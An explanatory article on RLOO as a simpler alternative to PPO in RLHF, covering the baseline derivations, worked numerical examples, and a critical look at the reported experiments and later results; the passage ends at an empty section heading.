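# REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) as a Simpler Alternative to PPO in RLHF

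## How RLHF works and how RLOO computes its update

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) is an algorithm for the last stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes answers and learns from scores that approximate human preferences. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a replacement for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then the standard algorithm for this stage. The paper argues that RLHF does not need some of PPO's components and reports better results without them.

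### The three stages of RLHF

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, not to answer requests well. RLHF partly corrects this in three stages.

The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers, usually written by people. Ahmadian and colleagues use the resulting model to initialise both the reward model and the policy. The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x.

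Next comes the reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a model to give each answer a single score r(x, y), using the loss

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so the scores have no natural zero. A score of 5 is neither good nor bad until one knows what other answers to the same prompt receive, and this turns out to matter a good deal for what follows.

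In the reinforcement learning stage the policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO or RLOO adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Chasing the score alone does not work: without some restraint, the policy's text loses coherence. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The shaped reward is

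R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The logarithm is positive when the policy is more likely than the reference model to write y, and negative when it is less likely. Its average over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which gives the "KL penalty" its name. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. Ahmadian and colleagues used 0.03 for summarising forum posts and, in most runs, 0.10 for dialogue. At β = 0.10, an answer loses about half a point of reward if the policy is about 150 times as likely as the reference model to write it.

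### REINFORCE and the use of a baseline

The reward model scores finished text, and the policy produces text by sampling one word-piece (token) after another. Sampling is a discrete choice, so no gradient flows back through it from the score to the policy's weights. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round this with an identity from calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Applied to the average reward, it gives

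∇ E[R(x, y)] = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) ]

where E denotes the average over answers drawn from the policy. The right-hand side is something a computer can estimate. It samples an answer, computes the direction in weight space that would make the answer more likely, and moves in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward.

The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with equal probability, controlled by one parameter, the log-odds of the better answer. The better answer earns a reward of 11 and the other earns 10. The true gradient is 0.25, but a single sample gives either +5.5 or −5, depending on which answer is drawn, so a great many samples must be averaged to get close to the true value. Nearly all of the noise comes from the 10 points of reward that both answers share.

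Subtracting a baseline b from the reward removes it. With b = 10.5 in the same example, both possible samples give exactly 0.25. The subtraction does not disturb the average, because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero:

E[ b ∇ log π(y|x) ] = b Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = b ∇ Σ π(y|x) = b ∇ 1 = 0

The sums run over all possible answers. The argument holds only if b is independent of the answer it is subtracted from, but b may depend on the prompt, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The difference R − b estimates the advantage, which is how much better the answer did than expected.

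The shaped reward R contains log π(y|x), so it changes as the weights change, and the gradient of the average reward gains a second term, the average of ∇R. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) gives this term for the general case. In RLHF, ∇R is −β ∇ log π(y|x), which averages to zero by the argument just given, so the algorithm can treat R as a fixed number once it has computed it.

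The remaining choice is the baseline. The simplest good one, also from Williams, is the moving average of all rewards so far in training. It takes little compute because it has no parameters to learn and needs only one answer per prompt. But it is the same number for every prompt. If the reward model tends to score answers to one prompt around 7 and answers to another around 3, a baseline of 5 makes nearly every answer to the first prompt look good and nearly every answer to the second look bad. The policy needs a signal that shows which answers were good for their particular prompt.

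### PPO in outline

PPO uses a finer baseline, with a separate value for each token. It treats each token as an action and each partial answer as a state. The reward model's score arrives only with the final token, and earlier tokens receive only their share of the KL penalty. To spread this late signal over the whole answer, PPO trains a second network, called the value network or critic, to predict the remaining reward from each partial answer. Generalized advantage estimation then computes each token's advantage by comparing the critic's prediction with the rewards and predictions that follow.

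PPO also limits the size of each update through clipping. It computes the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the slightly older policy that generated the answer, and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a set range.

RLOO needs less memory than PPO because it has no value network. *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), a post from Hugging Face, the company behind the open-source training library TRL, counts four models that PPO loads: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. RLOO loads only the first three. The value network is itself a large language model that has to be trained alongside the policy, so it needs more resources than the reference and reward models, which are frozen and only have to be run.

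RLOO also treats the whole answer, rather than each token, as one action with one reward. Since log π(y|x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, every token gets the same advantage, so a weak sentence in a strong answer is reinforced along with the rest.

### The leave-one-out baseline

RLOO draws k answers to each prompt instead of one and judges each answer against the others. *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) proposed the estimator in the form that Ahmadian and colleagues adopted. Kool and colleagues trained a model to find short routes through 20 cities (the Travelling Salesman Problem), and it needed less data to reach a given performance when they drew several routes for the same map. The baseline is "free" because it is computed from samples already drawn.

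The idea is somewhat older. Dimitriev and Zhou (2021), in *ARMS*, a paper on gradient estimates for binary variables, trace the estimator to Salimans and Knowles (2014) and the 2019 workshop paper. Kool and colleagues (2020) credit the mean of the other samples to Mnih and Rezende (2016).

Write y₁, …, yₖ for the k answers to prompt x, and Rᵢ for the shaped reward of answer yᵢ. The baseline for answer i is the mean reward of the other k − 1 answers:

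bᵢ = (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} Rⱼ

and the RLOO estimate of the gradient is

(1/k) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − bᵢ) ∇ log π(yᵢ|x)

One training step then runs as follows.

1. The policy writes k answers to each prompt in the batch.
2. The reward model scores every answer, and the policy and the reference model each compute its log-probability. Together these give the shaped rewards.
3. For each answer, the algorithm subtracts the mean shaped reward of the other answers to the same prompt.
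4. It multiplies the result by the gradient of that answer's log-probability, averages over all the answers, and updates the weights.

The proof that this estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, takes a few lines; *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) contains a version of it. Fix the prompt and look at answer i. The part of its term that contains Rᵢ is ordinary REINFORCE, so its average is the true gradient. That leaves the part with the baseline. The policy draws the k answers independently, so the rewards of the others, and hence bᵢ, are independent of yᵢ given the prompt. The average of the product is then the product of the averages:

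E[ bᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ|x) ] = E[bᵢ] · E[ ∇ log π(yᵢ|x) ] = E[bᵢ] · 0 = 0

Each of the k terms therefore equals the true gradient on average, and so does their mean. The baseline bᵢ equals, on average, the expected reward for the prompt, which PPO's value network has to learn to predict before the first token is generated. For this reason, Ahmadian and colleagues compare the baseline to a value function that has no parameters and is estimated anew at every step.

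The proof assumes that the current policy generated the answers. Ahmadian and colleagues took two gradient steps on each batch of answers, both for RLOO and for the other algorithms. The first step changes the policy slightly, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly for the second.

There is a more convenient way to write the advantage. Let R̄ be the mean reward of all k answers, including answer i. The other answers' rewards sum to kR̄ − Rᵢ, which gives

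Rᵢ − bᵢ = Rᵢ − (kR̄ − Rᵢ)/(k − 1) = (kRᵢ − kR̄)/(k − 1) = (k/(k − 1)) (Rᵢ − R̄)

So a program can compute one mean per prompt, subtract it from every reward, and multiply the result by k/(k − 1). Subtracting the full group mean without that multiplication makes each answer's own reward part of its baseline, which breaks the independence that the proof relies on. By the same identity, this shrinks the average gradient to (k − 1)/k of its true size, or three quarters for k = 4, but doesn't change its direction. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, note that a slightly higher learning rate makes up for an error of this kind.

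### A worked example

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a prompt and their shaped rewards are 1, 2, 5 and 8 (values from Hugging Face's sample code). The group mean is 4.

| Answer | Reward | Mean of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5.00 | −4.00 |
| B | 2 | 4.67 | −2.67 |
| C | 5 | 3.67 | +1.33 |
| D | 8 | 2.67 | +5.33 |

The shortcut gives the same figures. The rewards differ from the group mean by −3, −2, +1 and +4, and multiplying these differences by 4/3 gives the last column.

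The update pushes C and D up and A and B down. The push on D is four times as strong as the push on C, and the push on A is one and a half times as strong as the push on B. These ratios compare the weights on each answer's log-probability gradient. The resulting change in probability also depends on how the answers share the model's parameters. REINFORCE without a baseline would have pushed all four answers up, including A, the worst, with weights in the proportions 1 : 2 : 5 : 8 for A through D.

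The same code contains two more prompts, whose answers score 2, 3, 6, 9 and 3, 4, 7, 10. Their advantages are identical to those in the table, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt also adds it to every baseline. If all prompts instead shared one baseline, the mean of the twelve rewards (5), the advantages would be −4, −3, 0 and +3 for the first prompt but −2, −1, +2 and +5 for the third. The third prompt's answers would get a net upward push only because the reward model scores answers to that prompt higher overall.

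Under RLOO, the advantages for a prompt always sum to zero. If all four answers open with the same words, their contributions to the update cancel exactly for those words, and only the text from the point where the answers diverge affects the update. To this extent, RLOO can distinguish which parts of an answer mattered, even without a critic. When every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. This is rare with the graded scores of a reward model but common when a grader marks answers only as right or wrong. Wan and colleagues encountered it with questions that their agent always or never got right.

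### Two answers per prompt

With k = 2 each answer's baseline is simply the other answer's reward, and RLOO takes a form familiar from elsewhere in machine learning. Call the answer with the higher shaped reward y⁺ and the other y⁻. In an appendix, Ahmadian and colleagues show that the loss becomes

½ [ R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) ] × [ −log π(y⁺|x) + log π(y⁻|x) ]

The second bracket is a plain contrastive loss, which raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. Other researchers had already used such losses to fine-tune language models on ranked answers. RLOO adds the first bracket, which weights each pair by half the gap in reward. Rewards of 8 and 1 give a weight of 3.5, while rewards of 5.2 and 5 give 0.1. The unweighted loss would treat both pairs alike. The weighting helps because it keeps the update small when the scores are close, which is when a learned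 reward model is most likely to rank two answers wrongly.

Dimitriev and Zhou prove that the leave-one-out estimate for any number of samples equals the average of the two-sample estimate over all pairs. Four answers form six pairs, so k = 4 gives six weighted comparisons from only twice as many answers as k = 2. In the table above, answer D scores 7 points higher than A, 6 higher than B and 3 higher than C, and its advantage is the mean of those differences, 5.33.

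### The price of the baseline

The moving-average baseline and PPO both work with one answer per prompt, but RLOO needs at least two, and Ahmadian and colleagues ran it with two and with four. Generating answers is slow because a language model writes them token by token, and the reward and reference models must then process each one. Ahmadian and colleagues identify the added sampling time as the method's drawback. If the number of answers per step is fixed, increasing k, the number of answers per prompt, reduces the number of prompts covered. For example, 512 answers cover 512 prompts at k = 1 but only 128 at k = 4.

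Each extra answer helps form the baseline and also contributes its own gradient estimate to the average. Still, a baseline built from a handful of samples is noisy. *Look Back* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with world models, calculates how much more variance RLOO has than a version of REINFORCE that uses the exact expected reward as its baseline. In a simple version of the calculation, if rewards for a prompt have variance σ², the mean of k − 1 of them has variance σ²/(k − 1), and the variance of the advantage is the sum of the two, σ² k/(k − 1). With an exact baseline it would be σ². RLOO's variance is twice that at k = 2, a third above it at k = 4, and about 14 per cent above it at k = 8, so most of the improvement in the baseline comes from the first few additional answers.

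## Three reasons given for dropping PPO, and the objections

PPO comes from a branch of reinforcement learning in which policies start from random weights, and several of its components are meant to keep this training stable. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF rarely has the problems these components address. After supervised fine-tuning, a language model already writes sensible answers, so they expect its gradient estimates to have fairly low variance and its policy to change too slowly for clipping to matter. Because the reward model scores only finished answers, they see no need to estimate the value of partial ones.

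*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had made a similar case a few months earlier. It pointed out that PPO makes no use of three properties of RLHF: answers are quick to generate, the chosen token fully determines the next state, and the reward arrives once, at the end. The ReMax algorithm is REINFORCE with a different baseline. For each prompt, the policy also generates an answer by always taking the most probable token, and ReMax subtracts that answer's reward from the sampled answer's reward. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way took about 46 per cent less GPU memory than PPO, because ReMax doesn't need a value network or the memory to train one. ReMax uses its extra answer only as a baseline, whereas RLOO also learns from every answer it samples.

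### Variance and generalized advantage estimation

PPO reduces noise with generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Let s_t be the prompt plus the tokens written before token t, V(s_t) the value network's prediction of the reward still to come, and R_t the reward for token t (only a share of the KL penalty, except at the last token). GAE starts from the one-step error

δ_t = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

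and adds up the errors from token t onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

Â_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0, the advantage of token t is the change in the critic's prediction across that token. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves the total reward from token t onwards minus V(s_t). Suppose the critic predicts 2.0 before a token and 2.6 after it, the finished answer scores 5, and the KL penalty is negligible. The token's advantage is then 0.6 at λ = 0 and 3.0 at λ = 1.

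A low λ reduces the variance of the estimate because it gives little weight to what happened later in the answer. But the estimate then relies on the critic's prediction V(s_{t+1}), which depends on the token the policy chose, so an error in that prediction biases the gradient. At λ = 1 the only remaining prediction is V(s_t), which the critic makes before the token is chosen. It therefore acts as a baseline and cannot bias the gradient, however wrong it is.

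Ahmadian and colleagues trained PPO with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with each increase in λ, so they conclude that the noise was never bad enough to justify accepting bias. They attribute this to the policy's starting point. They note that earlier reports of REINFORCE failing on language tasks came from models with random or weak initial weights, whereas supervised fine-tuning concentrates probability on a few tokens. In their Llama dialogue model, after the first token of an answer, about 60 per cent of the probability at each step falls on the most likely token and over 90 per cent on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000.

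These percentages describe single tokens, but the noise in the gradient depends on how much whole answers and their rewards vary. If the top token had a 60 per cent chance at every step, the policy would choose it for every token of a 60-token answer less than once in a trillion attempts, so answers can still differ a lot.

The λ sweep is more direct evidence, but reward might rise with λ either because variance is harmless or because the value network's predictions were poor and a higher λ relies on them less. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) show how badly a value network can fail in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, where the model reasons at length before it answers. With ordinary PPO at λ = 0.95, the model's answers became much shorter, and it solved only 5.6 per cent of problems from the American Invitational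 Mathematics Examination (AIME).

They traced the collapse to two faults in the value network. First, developers often initialise it from the reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and tends to give incomplete ones low scores. Its predictions therefore rise as an answer gets longer, and each rise produces a positive δ. Because Â_t adds up the later δ terms, the advantage is most overestimated for the earliest tokens, and the policy drifts towards short answers.

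The other fault is in the critic's training target, which standard PPO also computes with λ. The final reward reaches a token n places earlier with weight λⁿ, which is about 0.006 when λ is 0.95 and n is 100. Over most of a long answer, the critic therefore learns from its own predictions and hardly at all from the reward.

Yuan and colleagues fixed both faults. They pretrained the critic on answers from a fixed policy and set λ = 1 in the critic's training target, regardless of the policy's λ. The AIME score rose to 41.9, compared with 35.8 for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which, like RLOO, has no value network and compares answers to the same prompt. They then varied λ for the policy alone.

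| λ for the policy | AIME problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1.0 | 29.4 |

The setting that performed best in the sweep by Ahmadian and colleagues performed worst here. The tasks are very different. Yuan and colleagues allowed a context of about 8,000 tokens in these runs and rewarded answers only as right or wrong, while the Llama dialogue models of Ahmadian and colleagues wrote between 17 and 104 tokens on average, depending on the algorithm. Variance may well do harm in long proofs but not in short chat answers. Still, the result makes the original sweep harder to interpret. If that sweep also changed λ in the critic's target, as standard PPO does, then the critic was trained worst in the runs that relied on it most.

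### Clipping and old answers

To limit each update, PPO computes for every token the ratio

f_t = π(y_t|s_t) / π_old(y_t|s_t)

where π_old is the version of the policy that wrote the batch, and maximises

min( f_t Â_t , clip(f_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) Â_t )

The clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as when the policy generated it, and a token with a negative advantage stops contributing once it is less than 0.8 times as likely.

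Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average in their experiments. Keeping λ = 1 throughout, they turned off clipping and then also removed the ratio. The reward did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly. Without clipping and the ratio, PPO becomes what they call vanilla policy gradient, which is REINFORCE applied token by token with V(s_t) as a learned baseline.

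This test was unlikely to show a benefit from clipping. On the first gradient step after generation, π and π_old are the same model, so every ratio is 1 (rounding aside) and there is nothing to clip. The gradient of the ratio there is ∇π/π, which equals ∇ log π, so PPO and policy gradient make the same update. Ahmadian and colleagues took two gradient steps on each batch, so only the second could have shown a difference.

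Larger gaps between π and π_old appear when developers generate answers and train at the same time on separate GPUs. This saves a lot of time, but the policy learns from answers that an older version generated. To measure the harm, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (*Asynchronous RLHF*, 2024) trained a 410-million-parameter model to summarise forum posts. They generated N batches at once and then trained on them one after another, so the last batch was N − 1 updates old when the policy learned from it.

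PPO did best at N = 1, with fresh answers, and performed similarly at N = 2. As N grew, PPO and RLOO both performed much worse, even though Noukhovitch and colleagues had modified RLOO to handle old answers better. The most robust method was an online form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which samples two answers, ranks them with the reward model, and trains on the pair with a contrastive loss.

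The evidence that clipping is unnecessary covers only answers generated by the current model or a slightly older version of it. But PPO also does worse when trained on older answers, which suggests that clipping doesn't help much with them.

More recent work on reasoning tasks proposes other remedies. To correct for answers written by an older policy, an algorithm can weight each one by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that with REINFORCE and GRPO a few of these weights become so large that a handful of answers dominate the update. They lower the learning rate when this happens and use a baseline derived for old answers, which keeps training stable without a critic, even 128 steps off-policy. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method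 designed for old answers equals or beats GRPO on competition mathematics and code generation.

Comparing answers within a group also causes its own delay. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO cannot update until it has every answer in the group, and the ones that finish early go stale in the meantime. RLOO has the same constraint because each answer's baseline depends on the rewards of all the others. Lambert notes that one answer in a batch can take far longer to generate than the rest, so the wait can be long.

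### Rounding errors in whole-answer ratios

Hugging Face found a different problem with clipping when it added RLOO to its TRL library. Its implementation kept PPO's clipped loss but computed one ratio for the whole answer, to match RLOO's treatment of the answer as a single action. The developers worked in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In this format, a token's log-probability differs slightly between generation and training, even when the weights are identical.

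In PPO, each ratio covers one token and contains one rounding error. RLOO's ratio covers the whole answer and is the product of all the token ratios, so the errors accumulate. Hugging Face found that clipping removed the gradient from about 3 per cent of the batch data under PPO and from 20 to 40 per cent under RLOO. Taking more gradient steps per batch, which moves the policy further from π_old, did not change RLOO's figure much, so the cause was rounding rather than real movement of the policy.

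A rough calculation gives a similar number. The token ratios in Hugging Face's bf16 sample have a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the errors are independent, the logarithm of the ratio for a 50-token answer has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √50, or about 0.35. The clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2 are about 0.2 from zero in logarithms, so more than half of the answers would fall outside them. Clipping acts only when the update would push the ratio further out, so it would remove the gradient from about half of those answers, or 28 per cent of the total.

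The post's example, an answer with a ratio of about 12, exaggerates the effect because it adds up ten token log-probabilities from generation but only nine from training. With the same nine tokens in both sums, the ratio is about 0.98.

This strengthens the case against clipping in RLOO. Clipping seldom takes effect in PPO, but when it is applied to whole answers, it can discard a fifth or more of the data for no good reason. The plain REINFORCE loss has no ratio to clip, so it avoids the problem.

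### Treating the answer as one action

In most reinforcement learning problems, the environment responds to each action, often unpredictably, and may give rewards along the way, so it helps to evaluate intermediate states. In RLHF, the next state is certain and the only reward for quality comes at the end. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore treat the task as a bandit problem, in which the policy makes one choice (the answer) and receives one reward. The objective stays the same because the token log-probabilities sum to log π(y|x) and the token rewards to R(x, y).

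The reduction changes the update very little. For token t, REINFORCE with a baseline b uses

( R(x, y) − b ) ∇ log π(y_t|s_t)

and vanilla policy gradient uses

( R_t + … + R_T − V(s_t) ) ∇ log π(y_t|s_t)

where T is the last token. The two reward totals differ only by the KL shares of tokens already written. What really differs is the baseline, which is a single number for the whole answer in the first case and a new prediction for every token in the second. Both updates are correct on average. The learned baseline ought to be less noisy if the critic predicts well.

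Ahmadian and colleagues compared the two, using the moving average of past rewards as REINFORCE's baseline. They used GPT-4 to judge each model's answers against the original answers in the dataset.

| Task and base model | REINFORCE with baseline, win rate (%) | Vanilla policy gradient, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising posts, Pythia | 70.7 | 70.4 |
| Dialogue, Pythia | 37.9 | 36.4 |
| Dialogue, Llama | 55.3 | 52.3 |

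A crude baseline that ignores even the prompt did at least as well as a critic, a second large network that made a prediction for every token. This is good evidence that the critic was not worth the extra memory and computation in these runs. It is weaker evidence that knowing the value of a partial answer is useless, because a critic that predicts badly would produce the same near-tie.

### Credit for individual steps

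The bandit view provides no way to tell which part of an answer earned the reward. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from school algebra, in which the model must find g(4), given that f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. It should solve f(x) = 4 for x, but in its second step it sets out to find f(4) instead. That step lowers the estimated probability of a correct answer by 0.6, and no other step changes it. RLOO would give the same negative advantage to every token in the solution, including those in the first sentence, which correctly restates the question.

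Kazemnejad and colleagues measure the value of a partial solution directly. Since a language model can resume from any point in a text, they have the policy write nine continuations from the end of each reasoning step and use the share that reach the right answer as the value. The advantage of a step is the change in this share across the step. The rest of the algorithm is PPO, so comparing the method with PPO isolates the effect of better value estimates.

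VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, RLOO and GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems, with models of both 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. On the harder set, its training steps took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and up to twice as long for the large one. But it needed far fewer steps, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO took with the small model and about two thirds with the large one. These timings provide little evidence about RLOO, however. All the methods trained on the same number of answers, but VinePPO also generated many continuations that did not count towards that number. RLOO might have closed some of the accuracy gap with an equal amount of sampling.

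The same experiments help explain why Ahmadian and colleagues lost so little by dropping the critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues gave PPO's value network five possible next steps and checked whether it ranked the best one first. For most of training it did little better than chance, although it looked well trained by the usual statistical measure. Its errors also grew later in the solution, where the text is less like its training data. When they tuned PPO, λ = 1 worked best, as it had for Ahmadian and colleagues, which one would expect if the critic's predictions are unreliable. Their results support removing PPO's critic but also count against the claim that partial answers need no modelling, at least in mathematics.

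Ahmadian and colleagues limit their claims to rewards based on human preferences. The score of a short reply, such as the one in their appendix about why stretching too hard hurts, probably doesn't depend on any single step. The score of a long chain of reasoning often does, and there a learned critic can also work if developers train it carefully. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added further changes to the repaired critic described above. One sets λ by the length l of the answer, as 1 − 1/(0.05 l), which gives 0.8 for 100 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO and 50 for DAPO, a strong method without a value network.

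Some of the 10-point lead over DAPO comes from changes other than the critic. The score fell to 54 when Yue, Yuan and colleagues removed an extra loss term that makes the model imitate its own correct answers, and to 55 when they drew one answer for each of 8,192 prompts instead of 16 for each of 512. They attribute the benefit of drawing 16 answers to the contrast between good and bad answers to the same prompt, which is also the signal RLOO uses.

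## What the experiments found and whether the results held up

Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with five other training methods on two public datasets. TL;DR pairs Reddit posts with short summaries and includes 93,000 human judgements of which of two summaries is better. Helpful and Harmless (HH), from the AI company Anthropic, contains 112,000 pairs of chatbot replies with the preferred one marked. The base model for both was Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They repeated the HH experiments with Llama-7B to see whether a different base model changed the outcome.

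The comparison included PPO, vanilla policy gradient, REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline, and two methods that don't use policy gradients. Reward-Ranked Fine-Tuning (RAFT) samples k answers to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the policy to imitate it. DPO, in its usual form, trains the policy directly on the human preference pairs, without using a separate reward model or sampling new answers during training.

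GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with the dataset's reference summaries for TL;DR and its human-preferred replies for HH. The win rate is the share of 1,000 test prompts on which GPT-4 chose the model's answer.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia (%) | HH, Pythia (%) | HH, Llama (%) | Mean answer length, HH, Llama (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
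| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 | 52.8 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

RLOO has the highest win rate in all three settings, though not always with the same k. With 1,000 prompts, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so a gap of two or three points between methods is weak evidence of a real difference. The paper gives one figure per method and doesn't show how much results vary across repeated training runs.

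Sampling four answers per prompt (k = 4) instead of two raised RLOO's average win rate only from 61.3 to 61.9, and on HH with Pythia the win rate fell. With k = 4, RLOO beat DPO by 11.3 points on TL;DR but by only 2.2 points on HH with Llama. DPO also beat REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline on HH with both models, so the claim that REINFORCE-style methods outperform DPO holds on HH only for RLOO.

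The dialogue results measure only helpfulness, although the dataset is named for both helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged which reply was more helpful, and its instructions did not mention harmlessness, so a model could win by complying with a request it should refuse.

### Robustness compared with RAFT

RAFT came closest to RLOO overall. Ahmadian and colleagues ran two further tests to see how the two methods differ when the ranking of the sampled answers becomes less reliable.

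The first test compared RLOO and RAFT at KL penalties (β) of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, training Pythia on HH with k = 2. At 0.1, both methods ended equally far from the reference model, and RLOO earned more reward. At the higher settings, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and also drifted further from the reference model, although the penalty is meant to limit drift. A likely reason is that in RAFT the penalty affects only which answer the policy imitates. If both answers have drifted, the policy still learns to imitate one of them. RLOO uses the size of the difference in penalty and makes the worse answer less likely.

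The second test added random noise to the reward model's scores, with a standard deviation σ of 1, 3 or 5. Both methods lost reward, but RAFT lost far more at 3 and 5. To see why, suppose one of two answers deserves a score 1 point higher than the other, and each score receives independent noise. RAFT picks the better answer 76 per cent of the time at σ = 1, 59 per cent at σ = 3 and 56 per cent at σ = 5. By then the model is learning to imitate nearly random samples of its own output, and imitating random samples produces an average gradient of zero. RLOO weights the pair by half the gap in scores, which averages 0.5 at any noise level. Noise makes single updates less reliable, but the errors cancel over many updates.

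These are harsh conditions. The main dialogue runs used β = 0.1, and in the Llama runs the rewards of RLOO's answers had a standard deviation of about 1.7, so noise of 3 or 5 is larger than the real differences. The win rates for k = 4 suggest that the advantage over RAFT is smaller in milder conditions.

### How strong was the PPO baseline?

According to the paper's introduction, vanilla policy gradient led PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 points, but the minimum calculated from the win rates is slightly lower.

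| Lead over PPO (points) | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla policy gradient | 2.8 | 7.2 | 20.3 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 3.1 | 8.7 | 23.3 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 6.6 | 18.4 | 30.2 |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 10.3 | 14.5 | 32.1 |

Some of RLOO's lead over PPO reflects extra sampling. Each training step used the same number of prompts regardless of k, so RLOO with k = 4 learned from four times as many answers as PPO. REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline is the fairer comparison because it draws one answer per prompt, as PPO does. It leads PPO by 3.1 points on TL;DR. The other 7.2 points of RLOO's lead came with the additional answers and the better baseline they provide.

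On HH with Llama, even REINFORCE leads PPO by 23.3 points, but the PPO model looks faulty in this setting. Its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, about a dozen words, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with k = 4. A judge asked to pick the more helpful reply will seldom choose one that short.

The 20.3-point gap between PPO and vanilla policy gradient is probably due to λ, the setting that controls how far PPO relies on its critic. Removing clipping and the probability ratio had hardly affected the reward, so most of the gap must come from λ or from a failed run. The paper's training details give no λ for the PPO models in the table. But Ahmadian and colleagues ran their λ sweep on this same task, HH with Llama, and λ = 1 did best, so the table seems to show PPO at a setting they already knew to be worse. A low λ can also shorten answers, as it did in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics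 experiments.

Among the other methods too, win rates on HH with Llama rise with answer length up to about 60 tokens, in the order PPO, vanilla policy gradient, REINFORCE, RAFT with k = 2, RLOO with k = 2 and RLOO with k = 4. Better training may have produced fuller answers, or GPT-4 may have preferred longer ones. Length alone is not enough, since DPO's replies were by far the longest but did not win most often. The paper doesn't compare the methods at equal length, so we can't separate the two explanations.

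Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and RAFT but only two for PPO and vanilla policy gradient. The extra option gave RLOO no advantage, because they then used 10⁻⁶ for all four methods and had tried that rate for each. However, it was the lowest rate they tried, and PPO may have needed a lower one, or a separate one for its critic. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes an open-source training library, set the critic's learning rate 18 times higher than the policy's. The resulting PPO model beat its supervised starting point on 63.5 per cent of 160 prompts, compared with 60.1 per cent for DPO. With a standard error of 3.8 points, the two are effectively tied, but PPO did much better relative to DPO than it had on HH with Llama, where it trailed by 30 points.

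### Retests on summarisation

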